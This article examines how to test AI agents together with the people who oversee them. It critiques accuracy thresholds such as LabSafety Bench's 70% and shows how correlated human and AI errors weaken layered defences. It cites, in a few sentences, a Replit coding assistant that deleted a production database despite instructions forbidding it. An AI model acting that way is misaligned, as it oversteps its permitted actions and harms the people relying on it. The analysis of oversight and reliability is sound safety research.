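# Testing the safety of AI agents together with the people who oversee them

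## AI agents, benchmarks and the people who oversee them

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands or retrieving records. Many agents work with people, who set the task and often also approve what the agent proposes, correct it, or take over the cases it cannot finish. Together they form a human-AI team, meaning one or more people and one or more AI systems whose combined work produces the result that matters. Most tests cover only the agent. A developer runs it on a set of tasks and publishes the percentage it completes successfully. A test of the team measures how often a wrong result gets past both the agent and the person.

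### What an agent is and how a benchmark scores it

Researchers disagree about where a chatbot ends and an agent begins. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products, uses four properties instead of choosing a definition. It includes products that can work with little supervision, pursue a broad goal by breaking it into steps, change things outside the conversation, and handle vague instructions across a range of tasks. The index turned some of these properties into practical checks. For example, a product had to make at least three calls to tools (outside programs or services that the agent can operate) without step-by-step instructions. Requiring a range of tasks is stricter than ordinary usage, in which a system that only processes refunds is still an agent.

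Agents pose a safety problem of their own because they can change things and so do harm directly, whereas a chatbot mostly does harm through a person who acts on its answer. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a coding assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Developers had published agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of the 30 products in the index. Agents also vary a lot in how much they do alone. Staufer and colleagues describe this by the user's role, which ranges from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer.

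A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them. For a language model, it is usually a list of questions with an answer key. For an agent, the tasks often come with a simulated workplace. In τ-bench (tau-bench), a well-known example, the agent handles customer service for an airline. It talks to customers, searches a database, and issues refunds or changes bookings. The agent's accuracy is the share of tasks it gets right.

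That number is repeatable and easy to compare, which largely explains its popularity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that researchers mostly report it as if it were the ability itself, so a model that does well on mathematics problems is taken to be able to reason mathematically. Unlike a ruler or a scale, *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) argues, a benchmark measures an abstract quality only indirectly, and that quality has no definite unit. A review of 445 language-model benchmarks, *Measuring what Matters* (2025), found weaknesses of this sort in nearly every paper. *The Benchmark Trap* concludes that many benchmarks are largely useless, which seems too strong, because a missing justification does not show that a test measures the wrong thing. The answer key can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks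 in τ-bench because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24, and accuracy rose markedly once they dropped the faulty tasks.

An accuracy threshold is a fixed score, such as 95%, that an AI working alone must reach before someone calls it safe or fit for use. Reaching it supports that judgment only if the benchmark's tasks are like the ones the agent will meet and one error is about as bad as another. The threshold also leaves out anyone who might check the agent's output before it takes effect. Aviation thresholds carry more information. The US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Unlike a 95% accuracy threshold, this target specifies the kind of failure and the amount of use over which to count it.

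### Three ways to divide the work

In an invented example, a shop's refund desk receives 1,000 requests, each of which it should either grant or refuse. An AI agent working alone decides 900 of them correctly. The shop can combine this agent with a clerk in three ways.

When the AI checks the person, the clerk decides each request and the agent issues a warning whenever it would have decided differently. Suppose the clerk gets 50 requests wrong and the agent, which is 90% accurate, gets 100 wrong. The number of the clerk's mistakes that the agent catches depends on which requests it gets wrong. If its errors include the same 50, it warns of none of the clerk's mistakes, so all 50 get through, and its other 50 errors cause false alarms. If its errors all fall on other requests, it warns of all 50 mistakes but also raises 100 false alarms. A clerk who judges each warning correctly then lets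 no mistakes through.

When the person checks the AI, the AI acts or proposes and the person approves, corrects or rejects. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who corrects errors in an AI-generated report. At the refund desk, the agent drafts all 1,000 decisions and the clerk signs them off. A careful clerk might catch 80 of the agent's 100 errors, leaving 20 customers with a wrong decision, while a hurried clerk might catch only 30, leaving 70. The agent's score does not include the catch rate, which is the share of its errors that the clerk catches.

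Under routed review, the shop accepts some of the agent's decisions without review and sends the rest to the clerk. If the clerk reviews 200 of the 1,000 decisions and those include 90 of the agent's 100 errors, the shop accepts only 10 errors without review. If the errors are spread evenly across all the decisions, it accepts 80, and the clerk can't reduce that number by checking more carefully.

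Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures "may be a useful assistant yet an unacceptable autonomous system", because an assistant's user acts as a backstop by reviewing the output before it takes effect. How well this works is an open question. Gaube and colleagues note that people who oversee AI miss wrong outputs, or notice them and fail to step in, and sometimes add errors of their own. They describe human oversight as deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce its risks. Overseers therefore need both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the power to act on it. An overseer with responsibility but no power provides only an illusion of control. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so an organisation may have to appoint a reviewer even if nobody knows how many errors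 that reviewer catches.

### Reliability and average accuracy

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) applies to AI an engineering definition of reliability that predates AI agents. A reliable system keeps doing its intended job for a period and under conditions that its makers have specified. Anyone claiming reliability has to say what counts as a failure, describe the conditions and provide evidence, and they need new evidence when the model, its tools or its data change. On this view, average benchmark accuracy measures only capability.

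In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it and does the wrong thing, although no single part seems to have failed. Pan and colleagues also count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning lacks support and hands the case to a person. A benchmark that marks only final answers would record that handoff as a failure.

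Rabanser and colleagues split an agent's reliability into four parts. Consistency is whether it gets the same result when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it copes with reworded instructions and faulty tools, and predictability is whether its stated confidence predicts its success. Safety, in their narrow sense, is how often it breaks the rules and how bad the damage is when it does. To measure consistency of outcome, they run each task several times, calculate its success rate *p*, and average (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks. The result is 1 if the agent either always succeeds or always fails on each task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time on every task.

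Consistency matters to people who work with an agent, as two hypothetical agents with 90% accuracy show. A steady agent solves the same nine tasks out of ten every time and always fails the tenth, so its consistency is 1. An erratic agent has a 90% chance of success on every task (*p* = 0.9), so its consistency is 0.64. People who work with the steady agent can learn not to give it the task it always fails. They can't do this with the erratic agent because it may fail at any task, and it has only about a 59% chance of getting the same task right five times in a row.

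Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task of two benchmarks. Accuracy rose substantially over the period, but overall reliability rose only a little. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. However, the consistency of outcomes across repeated runs of the same task stayed low for all the models. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks are a narrow base for these findings.

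### Ecological validity

All of these quantities can differ between testing and actual use. Ecological validity, in current usage, is how closely the conditions of a test resemble those in which people will rely on its result. The term originally had a different meaning, which is still useful.

The psychologist Egon Brunswik (1903–1955) coined the term "ecological validity" for how well a cue predicts a property of the world. Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience*, illustrate this with someone who guesses a stranger's age from hair colour, skin, posture and clothing. The ecological validity of hair colour is its correlation with actual age, which may not match how heavily the observer relies on it. The same should hold for a person who checks an agent. The agent's stated confidence is a cue to whether its answer is right, and Rabanser and colleagues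 measured something close to Brunswik's quantity when they checked how well that confidence separates successes from failures. On GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, this separation has not noticeably improved, and in some of the most recent models it got worse.

Brunswik also proposed representative design, in which experimenters define the set of situations they want to generalise to and draw a sample from it. This keeps the natural correlations between cues intact. Psychologists at the time sampled people carefully but invented the situations they tested them in. In rat experiments, for example, food might always be behind a black door and never a white one, so door colour predicted food perfectly, as cues in nature seldom do. *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes* (2024) applies representative design to the written patient cases that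 researchers use to test symptom-checker apps. If researchers vary a patient's age independently of everything else, the test loses the real link between age and disease.

Kenneth Hammond, a former student of Brunswik's, spent decades defending both ideas. *Representative Design* (Hammond, 1998) describes a "double standard" in psychology. Studies would have 50 to several hundred people judge a single person, then report on how people judge others in general. A study in which fifty reviewers judged one faulty AI answer would have the same defect.

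From about 1974, prominent psychologists began to use "ecological validity" to mean how lifelike an experiment was. Hammond (1978) was already objecting to this in *Psychology's Scientific Revolution*, complaining that they had given a new meaning to a term with three decades of settled use and had confused it with representative design. Part of the objection is about wording, but the more important part is that phrases like "real life" let researchers avoid saying which conditions they want to generalise to. Hammond also found it ironic that people who called for ecological validity were really asking for some version of representative design.

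Kihlstrom (2021) disputes the complaint in *Ecological Validity and “Ecological Validity”*, holding that both uses are legitimate because the ecological validity of an experiment's cues determines that of the experiment. Schmuckler (2026), in the encyclopedia entry *Ecological Validity*, adds that ideas inevitably change over time. The modern sense is clearly dominant now, and it does little harm as long as anyone using it specifies who the users are, what work they are doing and how much time they have to check.

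It is easily confused with external validity and construct validity. External validity is broader. *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) describes it as whether a result also holds for other people, tasks and situations. Construct validity concerns what is measured rather than the setting, for instance whether a score on a maths test reflects mathematical ability.

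A benchmark could have every kind of validity as a test of the agent alone and still not measure what matters to the shop's customers, which is whether the decision they get is right, whoever made it. The probability that it is right is the joint reliability of clerk and agent, which depends on the errors of each and on how often both fail on the same request. What must we measure, then, to know whether an agent is safe when used by the people it is meant for?

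## The case against judging an agent by an accuracy threshold

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tests AI models with questions about dangers in scientific laboratories. No model scored above 70% at identifying hazards, which the paper treated as too low for reliable use. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a version of the work in 2026. In February of that year, Radpour (2026) replied in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* that a score for the AI alone doesn't show how safe a laboratory will be once people and AI work there together. Radpour is right about that, but some of the supporting claims are weak, and the reply doesn't cover an agent that designs or runs the experiment itself.

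### What LabSafety Bench measured

According to the June 2025 revision of its preprint, the benchmark has 765 multiple-choice questions that follow the protocols of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, and 404 written laboratory scenarios with 3,128 open-ended questions about them. In the Hazards Identification Test, the model has to name the dangers in a scenario, and in the Consequence Identification Test, it has to predict what an unsafe action would lead to.

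In one scenario, a technician mixes chemicals that give off toxic gas. The sliding front of the fume hood, a ventilated cabinet, is open 18 inches, and cardboard boxes stand nearby. The answer key lists two hazards, toxic gas exposure and obstructed evacuation, so a model that answers "chemical spill and obstructed evacuation" has covered one of them. The score depends only on how many of the listed hazards an answer covers. Adding a mistaken hazard doesn't lower the score, so longer answers tend to score higher.

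Zhou and colleagues tested 19 models. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored highest on the text-only multiple-choice questions, with 86.55%, and every proprietary model scored above 70%. The scenarios were harder, and the best score on the Hazards Identification Test was 67.85%. These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may well do better. Higher scores wouldn't settle the dispute, because a laboratory would still have to work out what a score of 75% meant for its safety.

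The preprint's abstract states that no model achieves "the safety threshold required for reliable operation" and gives 70% as the score that none exceeded. The introduction also reports that no model exceeded 70%, but doesn't call it a threshold. Neither passage connects the number to an accident rate or to how well trained people do on the same test. The preprint's practical advice, that researchers should prefer models that do well on the benchmark and keep people overseeing them, is milder than its abstract. Radpour, responding to the journal version, describes a firmer conclusion, that current models are unsafe to deploy, particularly for designing experiments and running them autonomously. The trade magazine Lab Manager likewise presented the findings as a sign that laboratories are adopting AI before it is ready.

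Fifty volunteers, nearly all of them students with training in laboratory safety, also answered a sample of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions from memory. They averaged 65.52%, and the best scored 83%. The average trained student would therefore fail a 70% threshold on the easier part of the benchmark. Zhou and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-4o is more reliable than people, since laboratory workers normally review safety procedures before an experiment, and experts with reference books could score close to 100%. That caution is fair, and it applies to the models too, because a model in a laboratory works alongside a researcher, whom the benchmark leaves out. The benchmark also has no human score for the Hazards Identification Test, on which the 70% verdict is based.

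### Radpour's argument

Radpour calls this kind of evaluation "single-channel" because it treats the AI as if nothing else stood between a hazard and an accident. Safety engineers usually plan for several layers of defence, best known from the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. Larouzee (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, traces the model's development over about ten years, during and after the 1980s debates on human error. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, lists defences including alarms and automatic shutdowns, people such as pilots and surgeons, and written procedures. Each layer is like a slice of Swiss cheese, except that its holes keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice seldom does harm, and accidents usually happen only when the holes in many slices briefly line up.

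Radpour adds the AI as one more slice. People tire, so a researcher who is careful in the morning may be much less careful at night. They overlook things in plain view while concentrating on something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. After months of routine work, they come to accept deviations from the rules that haven't yet hurt anyone. A language model has none of these weaknesses, so Radpour expects it to miss different hazards from the ones people miss. Since a hazard goes undetected only if both miss it, an AI that finds 60% or 70% of hazards could make a laboratory safer even though it would be a poor safeguard by itself. In the fume hood scenario, the technician presumably knows about the gas already, so a model that mentions only the boxes has still helped.

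Radpour projects the effect for three pairings of person and AI. The combined figures come from multiplying the two miss rates. For example, if a person misses 20% of hazards and the AI misses 30% of those, 6% get past both.

| Person alone finds | AI alone finds | Both miss | Person and AI together find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 8% | 92% |
| 80% | 70% | 6% | 94% |
| 50% | 70% | 15% | 85% |

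On these numbers, an AI at the threshold helps the team only slightly more than one ten points below it. If the person finds 80% of hazards, raising the AI from 60% to 70% lifts the team from 92% to 94%, although that removes a quarter of the remaining misses. The person's state matters more. The 70% AI adds 14 points when the person finds 80% of hazards and 35 points when the person finds only half.

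No experiment produced these figures, and they hold only under generous conditions. The AI's misses must be independent of the person's, and the person must act on every correct warning and search as carefully as before. Radpour concedes that the last condition is uncertain because of automation complacency, in which people check less once they expect a system to be right.

### Whether people and AI miss different hazards

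People do miss hazards. Radpour points to expert observers who failed to notice conspicuous anomalies during routine diagnostic tasks. The claim that an AI's misses will be unrelated to theirs is harder to justify, because inattention is only one reason for missing a hazard. Lack of knowledge is another. Zhou and colleagues attribute students' low scores on the LabSafety Bench questions to reliance on memory and to inexperience, which means that the students didn't know the answers. A language model can lack knowledge too, plausibly of the same things, since people and models both learn from written safety guidance. Both could miss a hazard that the guidance neglects.

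Medical research gives Radpour's premise some support. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study in which people often knew the correct diagnosis when the AI failed. Groups containing both people and AI were the most accurate, which the researchers attributed to the two making systematically different errors. However, UCSF CODEX's summary for clinicians, *Human-AI collaboratives improve DxEx*, explains that the researchers used a method they had developed to combine the answers of clinicians and language models. No clinician had to decide whether to believe the AI. The cases were also written vignettes, which can't reproduce the lapses of attention that Radpour's argument depends on.

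LabSafety Bench could provide a more direct check. People and models answered the same 100 multiple-choice questions, so anyone with the individual answers could count how often both got the same question wrong. Average scores don't show this, even when broken down by topic.

*The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the holes in layers of protection as opening and closing at random, so that an accident happens when they align by chance. Multiplying the layers' miss rates fits that assumption, but it underestimates the risk when a single cause opens holes in several layers, as when a laboratory uses the same outdated manual to train its staff and to instruct its AI. If the AI misses the same hazards as the person, adding it helps less and may not help at all, just as an agent that shared all the refund clerk's errors caught none of them.

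### False alarms and ignored warnings

Radpour argues that a false alarm is "an operational friction, whereas a false negative is a systemic catastrophe." A false negative here is a hazard that nobody reports. The comparison seems right for a single hazard, since reading an unnecessary warning takes a few seconds and an explosion can kill someone. Radpour even sees some value in clumsy or wordy warnings, because they may make a researcher pause and look again.

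The problem arises when warnings accumulate. Suppose a researcher reviews 1,000 steps of laboratory work and notices 16 of the 20 that are hazardous. The AI finds 70% of the hazards, so it flags 14. Suppose it also flags one in ten of the 980 harmless steps. The researcher then has 112 warnings, of which 98 are false and 11 concern hazards the researcher had already noticed. Only about three point to hazards the researcher missed. A researcher who follows up all 112 catches about 94% of the hazards, as in Radpour's table, but one who tires of the warnings and follows up only half catches about 87%.

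We can't tell from the benchmark score which of these is more likely, because the marking ignores false alarms. A model that listed every hazard in the textbook for every scenario would score very well, but a working chemist would probably switch it off within a week. Two models that both score 67% could therefore be very different to work with.

False alarms can also do harm of their own. Taylor, Sangal and colleagues (2024) warn that interruptions, including AI alerts, break up doctors' work, prompt workarounds and lead to clinical errors. Radpour cites their review, *Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine*, in favour of AI support. A chemist who looks up from a reaction to dismiss a needless warning runs a similar risk, and the AI has then helped cause the inattention it was meant to prevent.

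### The clinical evidence

Radpour supports the projection with two results from medicine. One is that AI decision support reduced diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%, a relative fall of 45%. Radpour attributes this to recent prospective cohort studies, which follow patients forward in time, and cites a 2025 article by Liu and colleagues on human-AI teaming in healthcare. But Radpour doesn't give the number of patients, the kind of AI or the definition of an error, so readers should treat the figure as unconfirmed. Even if accurate, it doesn't show that the AI helped by catching lapses of attention. Doctors might have made fewer errors because they spent longer on each case, or because the AI supplied facts they didn't know. Radpour also takes the result as evidence that an AI works best as a simultaneous check rather than a replacement for the person, but a lower error rate alone doesn't show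 which arrangement works better.

The other result is a 37% reduction in misdiagnoses in emergency medicine, which Radpour attributes to Taylor and colleagues. Their article reviews opportunities and obstacles and reports no new data, and the 37% figure does not appear in its text. Taylor and colleagues write more cautiously that AI tools have so far been difficult to translate into effective clinical use, and that few have achieved both wide adoption and consistent clinical benefit.

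At least one study provides a direct counterexample. The University of Bern's *AI cannot prevent misdiagnoses* reports that a computerised diagnostic support system in emergency rooms had no measurable advantage over the usual way of making diagnoses. This shows that adding a layer of advice to a fallible person need not reduce errors, even when the multiplication looks favourable beforehand, though it doesn't show that other systems will fail, particularly if they use newer models. Radpour also appeals to a meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, which notes that such teams don't necessarily beat the better of their two members.

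### An agent that acts

The most serious gap in Radpour's reply is that it assumes a different division of work between AI and researcher. Radpour says that Zhou and colleagues reached their conclusion about AI that designs experiments and runs them autonomously, but the reply discusses AI that watches a researcher work and issues warnings.

When the AI checks the person's work, any mistake it misses would also have gone uncaught without it. Suppose a chemist writes 1,000 procedures and 20 contain a dangerous mistake. An AI reviewer that catches 70% of the mistakes leaves 6. One that catches nothing leaves all 20, the same number as having no reviewer. So as long as the chemist stays equally careful and the warnings do no damage, a poor reviewer can't make the laboratory less safe. A 60% score can therefore be good enough for that job.

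There is no such floor when the agent writes the procedures. Suppose it makes a dangerous mistake in 100 of the 1,000, and the chemist, now the reviewer, catches 80 of them, so 20 get through. The laboratory is no safer than when the chemist worked alone, even though it now has two layers of defence and a better reviewer than the AI was. The chemist's review still helps, since without it all 100 would have got through. But the number of hazards at the start now depends on the agent, and the review has to make up for any increase before it makes the laboratory safer than it was with the chemist alone.

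Radpour writes that an AI's active errors (as opposed to its omissions) are mostly false positives or wordy warnings. That is plausible for an adviser, though even an adviser can recommend the wrong reaction temperature. For an agent that operates equipment, an active error might be adding the wrong reagent. An agent may also act before anyone reviews the step, as the Replit coding assistant did when it deleted a production database, which leaves only one layer of protection. And if a laboratory asks the same model both to plan an experiment and to check the plan for hazards, the two layers probably share many of the same weaknesses.

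*How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide (or Bias) the Understanding and Analysis of Risks* explains that the holes in Reason's model include latent failures, which are weaknesses that begin with management or design rather than with the worker on the spot. It gives flawed technological design as an example. A badly designed agent can therefore be a hole in the defences, although Radpour's diagram shows AI only as an extra slice.

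Both sides of the dispute cite the same accident, a 2023 explosion at GMFC Labs in Visakhapatnam, India, in which static electricity ignited an ethanol pipeline. Zhou and colleagues use it to illustrate what a flawed AI decision might lead to, though they acknowledge that it mainly involved conventional risks. Radpour uses it to argue that people overlook static and need a second check. Both uses are speculative, because the accident isn't evidence that an AI would have caused such an explosion, or that one would have warned of it in time.

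A low hazard score is more worrying in an agent that will run experiments than in an adviser, because an agent that doesn't recognise a danger has little chance of avoiding it. But a high score would be only weak reassurance. LabSafety Bench tests what models write about hazards, and a model that can describe a danger in an exam answer may still create it halfway through a long procedure.

Radpour's central claim still holds. Whether an AI scores above or below 70% doesn't by itself determine whether it is safe to use. Even if the person heeds every correct warning, a person who finds 80% of hazards and an AI that finds 70% could together detect anywhere from 80% to 100%, depending on which hazards each misses. To narrow that range, Radpour proposes that benchmarks measure how often the person and the AI together detect a hazard, how much their errors overlap, and how often the person acts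 on the AI's warnings.

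## How to calculate the reliability of a person and an AI together

Radpour's estimate that a person and an AI would together find 94% of hazards comes from multiplying their miss rates of 20% and 30%. The calculation works only if their errors are independent and the person stays as careful as they were without the AI. Both conditions often fail, but we can adjust the calculation for each.

### Adding the overlap

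Call the person's miss rate *h* and the AI's miss rate *m*. Their errors are independent if knowing that one of them missed a hazard is no help in guessing whether the other did. The joint failure rate, which is the share of hazards that both miss, is then

joint failure = *h* × *m* = 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%

If the errors are not independent, we have to add their covariance:

joint failure = *h* × *m* + covariance

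The covariance is positive when the person and the AI tend to miss the same hazards, and negative when each tends to find what the other misses. In this example the joint failure rate can be from 0 to 20%, so the covariance lies between −6 and +14 percentage points.

Researchers more often report the error correlation, which is the covariance rescaled so that it never goes outside the range from −1 to 1. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, define it as the correlation between two yes-or-no facts about each case, namely whether the person is wrong and whether the AI is wrong. Writing it as *ρ*, the formula becomes

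joint failure = *h* × *m* + *ρ* × √(*h*(1 − *h*) × *m*(1 − *m*))

Guo and colleagues state this formula as part of a model of how confident people and AI systems are in their answers, but it follows from the definition of correlation and doesn't depend on the model. If the person misses 20% of hazards and the AI misses 30%, the square root is about 0.18. Even a correlation of 0.3 then adds 5.5 percentage points to the joint failure rate, raising it from 6% to 11.5%. The correlation can't exceed about 0.76 here, because the AI misses some hazards that the person finds. At that maximum, the AI catches nothing that the person missed.

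Correlations around 0.3 do occur. In an experiment described in *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), 136 people without forensic training and four AI models judged whether photographs were real or AI-generated. The photographs were of the kind people submit in legal disputes, such as pictures of dented cars or spoiled food. The correlation between the people and any one model was between 0.26 and 0.34. The correlation between any two models was much higher, from 0.66 to 0.84, although the models came from three different companies.

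### Easy and hard hazards

A person and an AI that never communicate can still miss the same hazards, because some hazards are hard for both to spot. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 hazards, 800 easy to spot and 200 hard. The person misses 5% of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones, or 20% overall. The laboratory can choose between two AI systems that each miss 30% overall. One has trouble with the same hazards as the person, and the other does badly on easy hazards but well on hard ones.

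| | Easy hazards missed (of 800) | Hard hazards missed (of 200) | Overall miss rate | Missed by person and AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 40 (5%) | 160 (80%) | 20% | |
| Similar AI | 140 (17.5%) | 160 (80%) | 30% | 135 (13.5%) |
| Contrasting AI | 280 (35%) | 20 (10%) | 30% | 30 (3%) |

We calculate the last column by multiplying the person's and the AI's miss rates separately for easy and hard hazards, assuming their errors are independent within each group. The person and the similar AI both miss 7 of the 800 easy hazards (5% × 17.5%) and 128 of the 200 hard ones (80% × 80%). The person and the contrasting AI both miss 14 easy hazards and 16 hard ones. The covariance is +7.5 percentage points for the similar AI and −3 for the contrasting AI.

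Two systems with the same benchmark score can therefore differ more than fourfold in how many hazards they let through when a person works with them. Improving the score may also help very little. If developers improved the similar AI until it missed only 5% of easy hazards, its overall miss rate would drop from 30% to 20%, but the joint failure rate would only drop from 13.5% to 13%. The improved AI would then pass an accuracy threshold of 75% and the contrasting AI would fail it, even though the contrasting AI and the person together miss fewer than a quarter as many hazards. The joint failure rate stays high because the improved AI has exactly the same miss rates as the person, so adding it is like adding a second person with the same weaknesses.

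The fake photographs provide a milder example with real data. Averaged over the six image generators that produced the fakes, people missed about 35% and the models about 56%, so multiplying suggests that a person and a typical model would both miss 19.5%. But people and models tended to have trouble with the same generators. People missed about half the images from Gemini 3 Pro, the hardest generator, and the models missed 94%. For Qwen, the easiest, people missed 7% and the models 2%. Multiplying the rates for each generator separately and then averaging gives 25.5%, about a third more joint failures. Even that figure assumes that people's and models' misses are independent within each generator's images. *Can You Trust What You See?* concludes that people and models make largely different mistakes. That is fair compared with how similar the models' mistakes are to each other, but the overlap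 between people and models is still large enough to matter.

Adding more AI systems helped much less than multiplying their miss rates would predict. All four models missed the same 38.8% of the fakes, compared with the 9.9% expected if their errors were independent. The best model alone missed about 42%, so the other three together caught only about another 3% of the fakes.

### Programs that fail together

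Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s. They hoped to make critical software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and then taking a vote among the programs' outputs, a method called N-version programming. Its expected benefit depended on the programs failing independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption directly.

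Knight and Leveson asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a trusted program. Six never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This actually happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once.

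Copying doesn't seem to explain this, since programs from the two universities also failed together. Some of the students had made the same mistake. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suspected that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. When they asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

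Supporters of the method disliked the finding, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had described the work inaccurately. Knight and Leveson had studied one small program, and they argued that voting would be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

Eckhardt and Lee had meanwhile explained mathematically why separate work doesn't guarantee independent failure. Their idea, as *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* sets it out, was to give each case a difficulty, defined as the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on it. If a case has difficulty *θ*, two separately written programs both fail on it with probability *θ*². Averaging over all cases gives

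joint failure = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The variance is positive whenever some cases are harder than others, so the probability that two such programs fail together must be higher than the product of their failure rates. In the laboratory example, the person's average difficulty is 0.2 and the variance is 0.09, so the probability of failing together is 0.2² + 0.09 = 0.13, or 13%, the same as for the second person with identical blind spots.

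Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programs developed in different ways, so that a case can be hard for one and easy for the other. The extended model replaces the variance with a covariance between the two difficulties, which, unlike a variance, can be negative. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, describe a negative covariance as even better than independence, because each program is then especially likely to succeed where the other fails. A person and an AI fit the extended model better than the original one, since they learn and work in different ways. Radpour's hope that they have different blind spots is therefore reasonable, but the mathematics does not guarantee it.

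AI systems share errors much as the students did. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. Of the 69 programs the agents attempted, 48 passed the initial tests. Two or more of these 48 failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected. Many had made the same geometrical mistake, computing the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in agents from several companies.

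Voting still helped, with groups of three programs averaging 131 failures per million inputs, compared with 387 for a single program. However, one very poor program accounted for more than half of the individual failures, and voting is good at overruling a single bad program. Voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

More accurate models don't necessarily solve the problem. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) had language models infer what their teammates in simulated tasks were trying to do. Replacing GPT-5.4-mini with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5 reduced the error rate from 32% to 11%. But the chance that three copies of the model all misread the same teammate only fell from 16% to 9%. If the copies' errors had been independent, it would have fallen to 0.15%. Most of the remaining errors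 were ones that every copy made. Beaumaster and Schrater found a milder version of the same pattern in people.

Research on human-AI teams still often assumes that human and AI errors are independent. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) does so for easy cases, where it treats human mistakes as rare and more or less random, though it acknowledges that the result changes if people and models share systematic weaknesses. The assumption is defensible for easy cases, and the laboratory example suggests it may not matter much there, since 128 of the 135 joint failures with the similar AI were on hard hazards.

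### When the AI changes what the person does

The formulas so far treat the person and the AI as two separate searches. In practice the person usually knows whether the AI has given a warning, and may look less carefully when it hasn't. We then need to know how often the person misses a hazard in each situation:

team misses = P(AI misses) × P(person misses when the AI is silent) + P(AI warns) × P(person fails to act on the warning)

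Suppose the AI misses 30% of hazards, and the person misses 60% of the ones on which it is silent. It correctly warns of the other 70%, and the person fails to act on 5% of those warnings. The result is

0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.18 + 0.035 = 21.5%

The person alone missed 20% of hazards, so this AI has made the laboratory slightly less safe, even though it detects 70% of them and the person nearly always heeds its warnings. The laboratory would be better off without the AI if the person misses more than 55% of the hazards the AI doesn't flag.

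Someone who misses only 20% of hazards overall could still miss 60% of the hazards that an AI misses, because those can be harder than average. With the similar AI, the person misses 135 of the 300 hazards that the AI misses, or 45%, without becoming any less careful. Automation complacency only has to add about ten more percentage points to cancel the benefit. With the contrasting AI, the person misses 10% of the hazards that the AI misses, so complacency would have to add much more.

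### The X-ray reading model

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) gives a fuller version of this calculation for breast cancer screening. A specialist, called a reader, examines X-ray images and decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. A computer aid marks features that the reader should look at. The aid is meant to prevent oversights, not to suggest a diagnosis.

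Strigini and colleagues began with a model in which the reader and the aid search separately and the reader then judges whatever either of them has found. The chance that both overlook a cancer is the product of their miss rates plus the covariance, and the reader can also dismiss a cancer that one of them did find. They decided that this model was unsafe to rely on, because readers may not look first and judge afterwards, so nobody can measure the two steps separately. Readers may also search differently because the aid is there, or take a feature more or less seriously depending on whether they or the aid spotted it.

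Their second model drops these assumptions. It uses the formula for an AI that influences the person, applies it separately to each class of case, and weights the results by how common each class is. They illustrated it with invented numbers of a realistic size:

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in ordinary practice | 90% | 10% |
| Aid fails to mark the cancer | 7% | 41% |
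| Reader misses it when the aid has marked it | 14% | 40% |
| Reader misses it when the aid has not | 18% | 90% |
| Reader's resulting miss rate | 14.3% | 60.5% |

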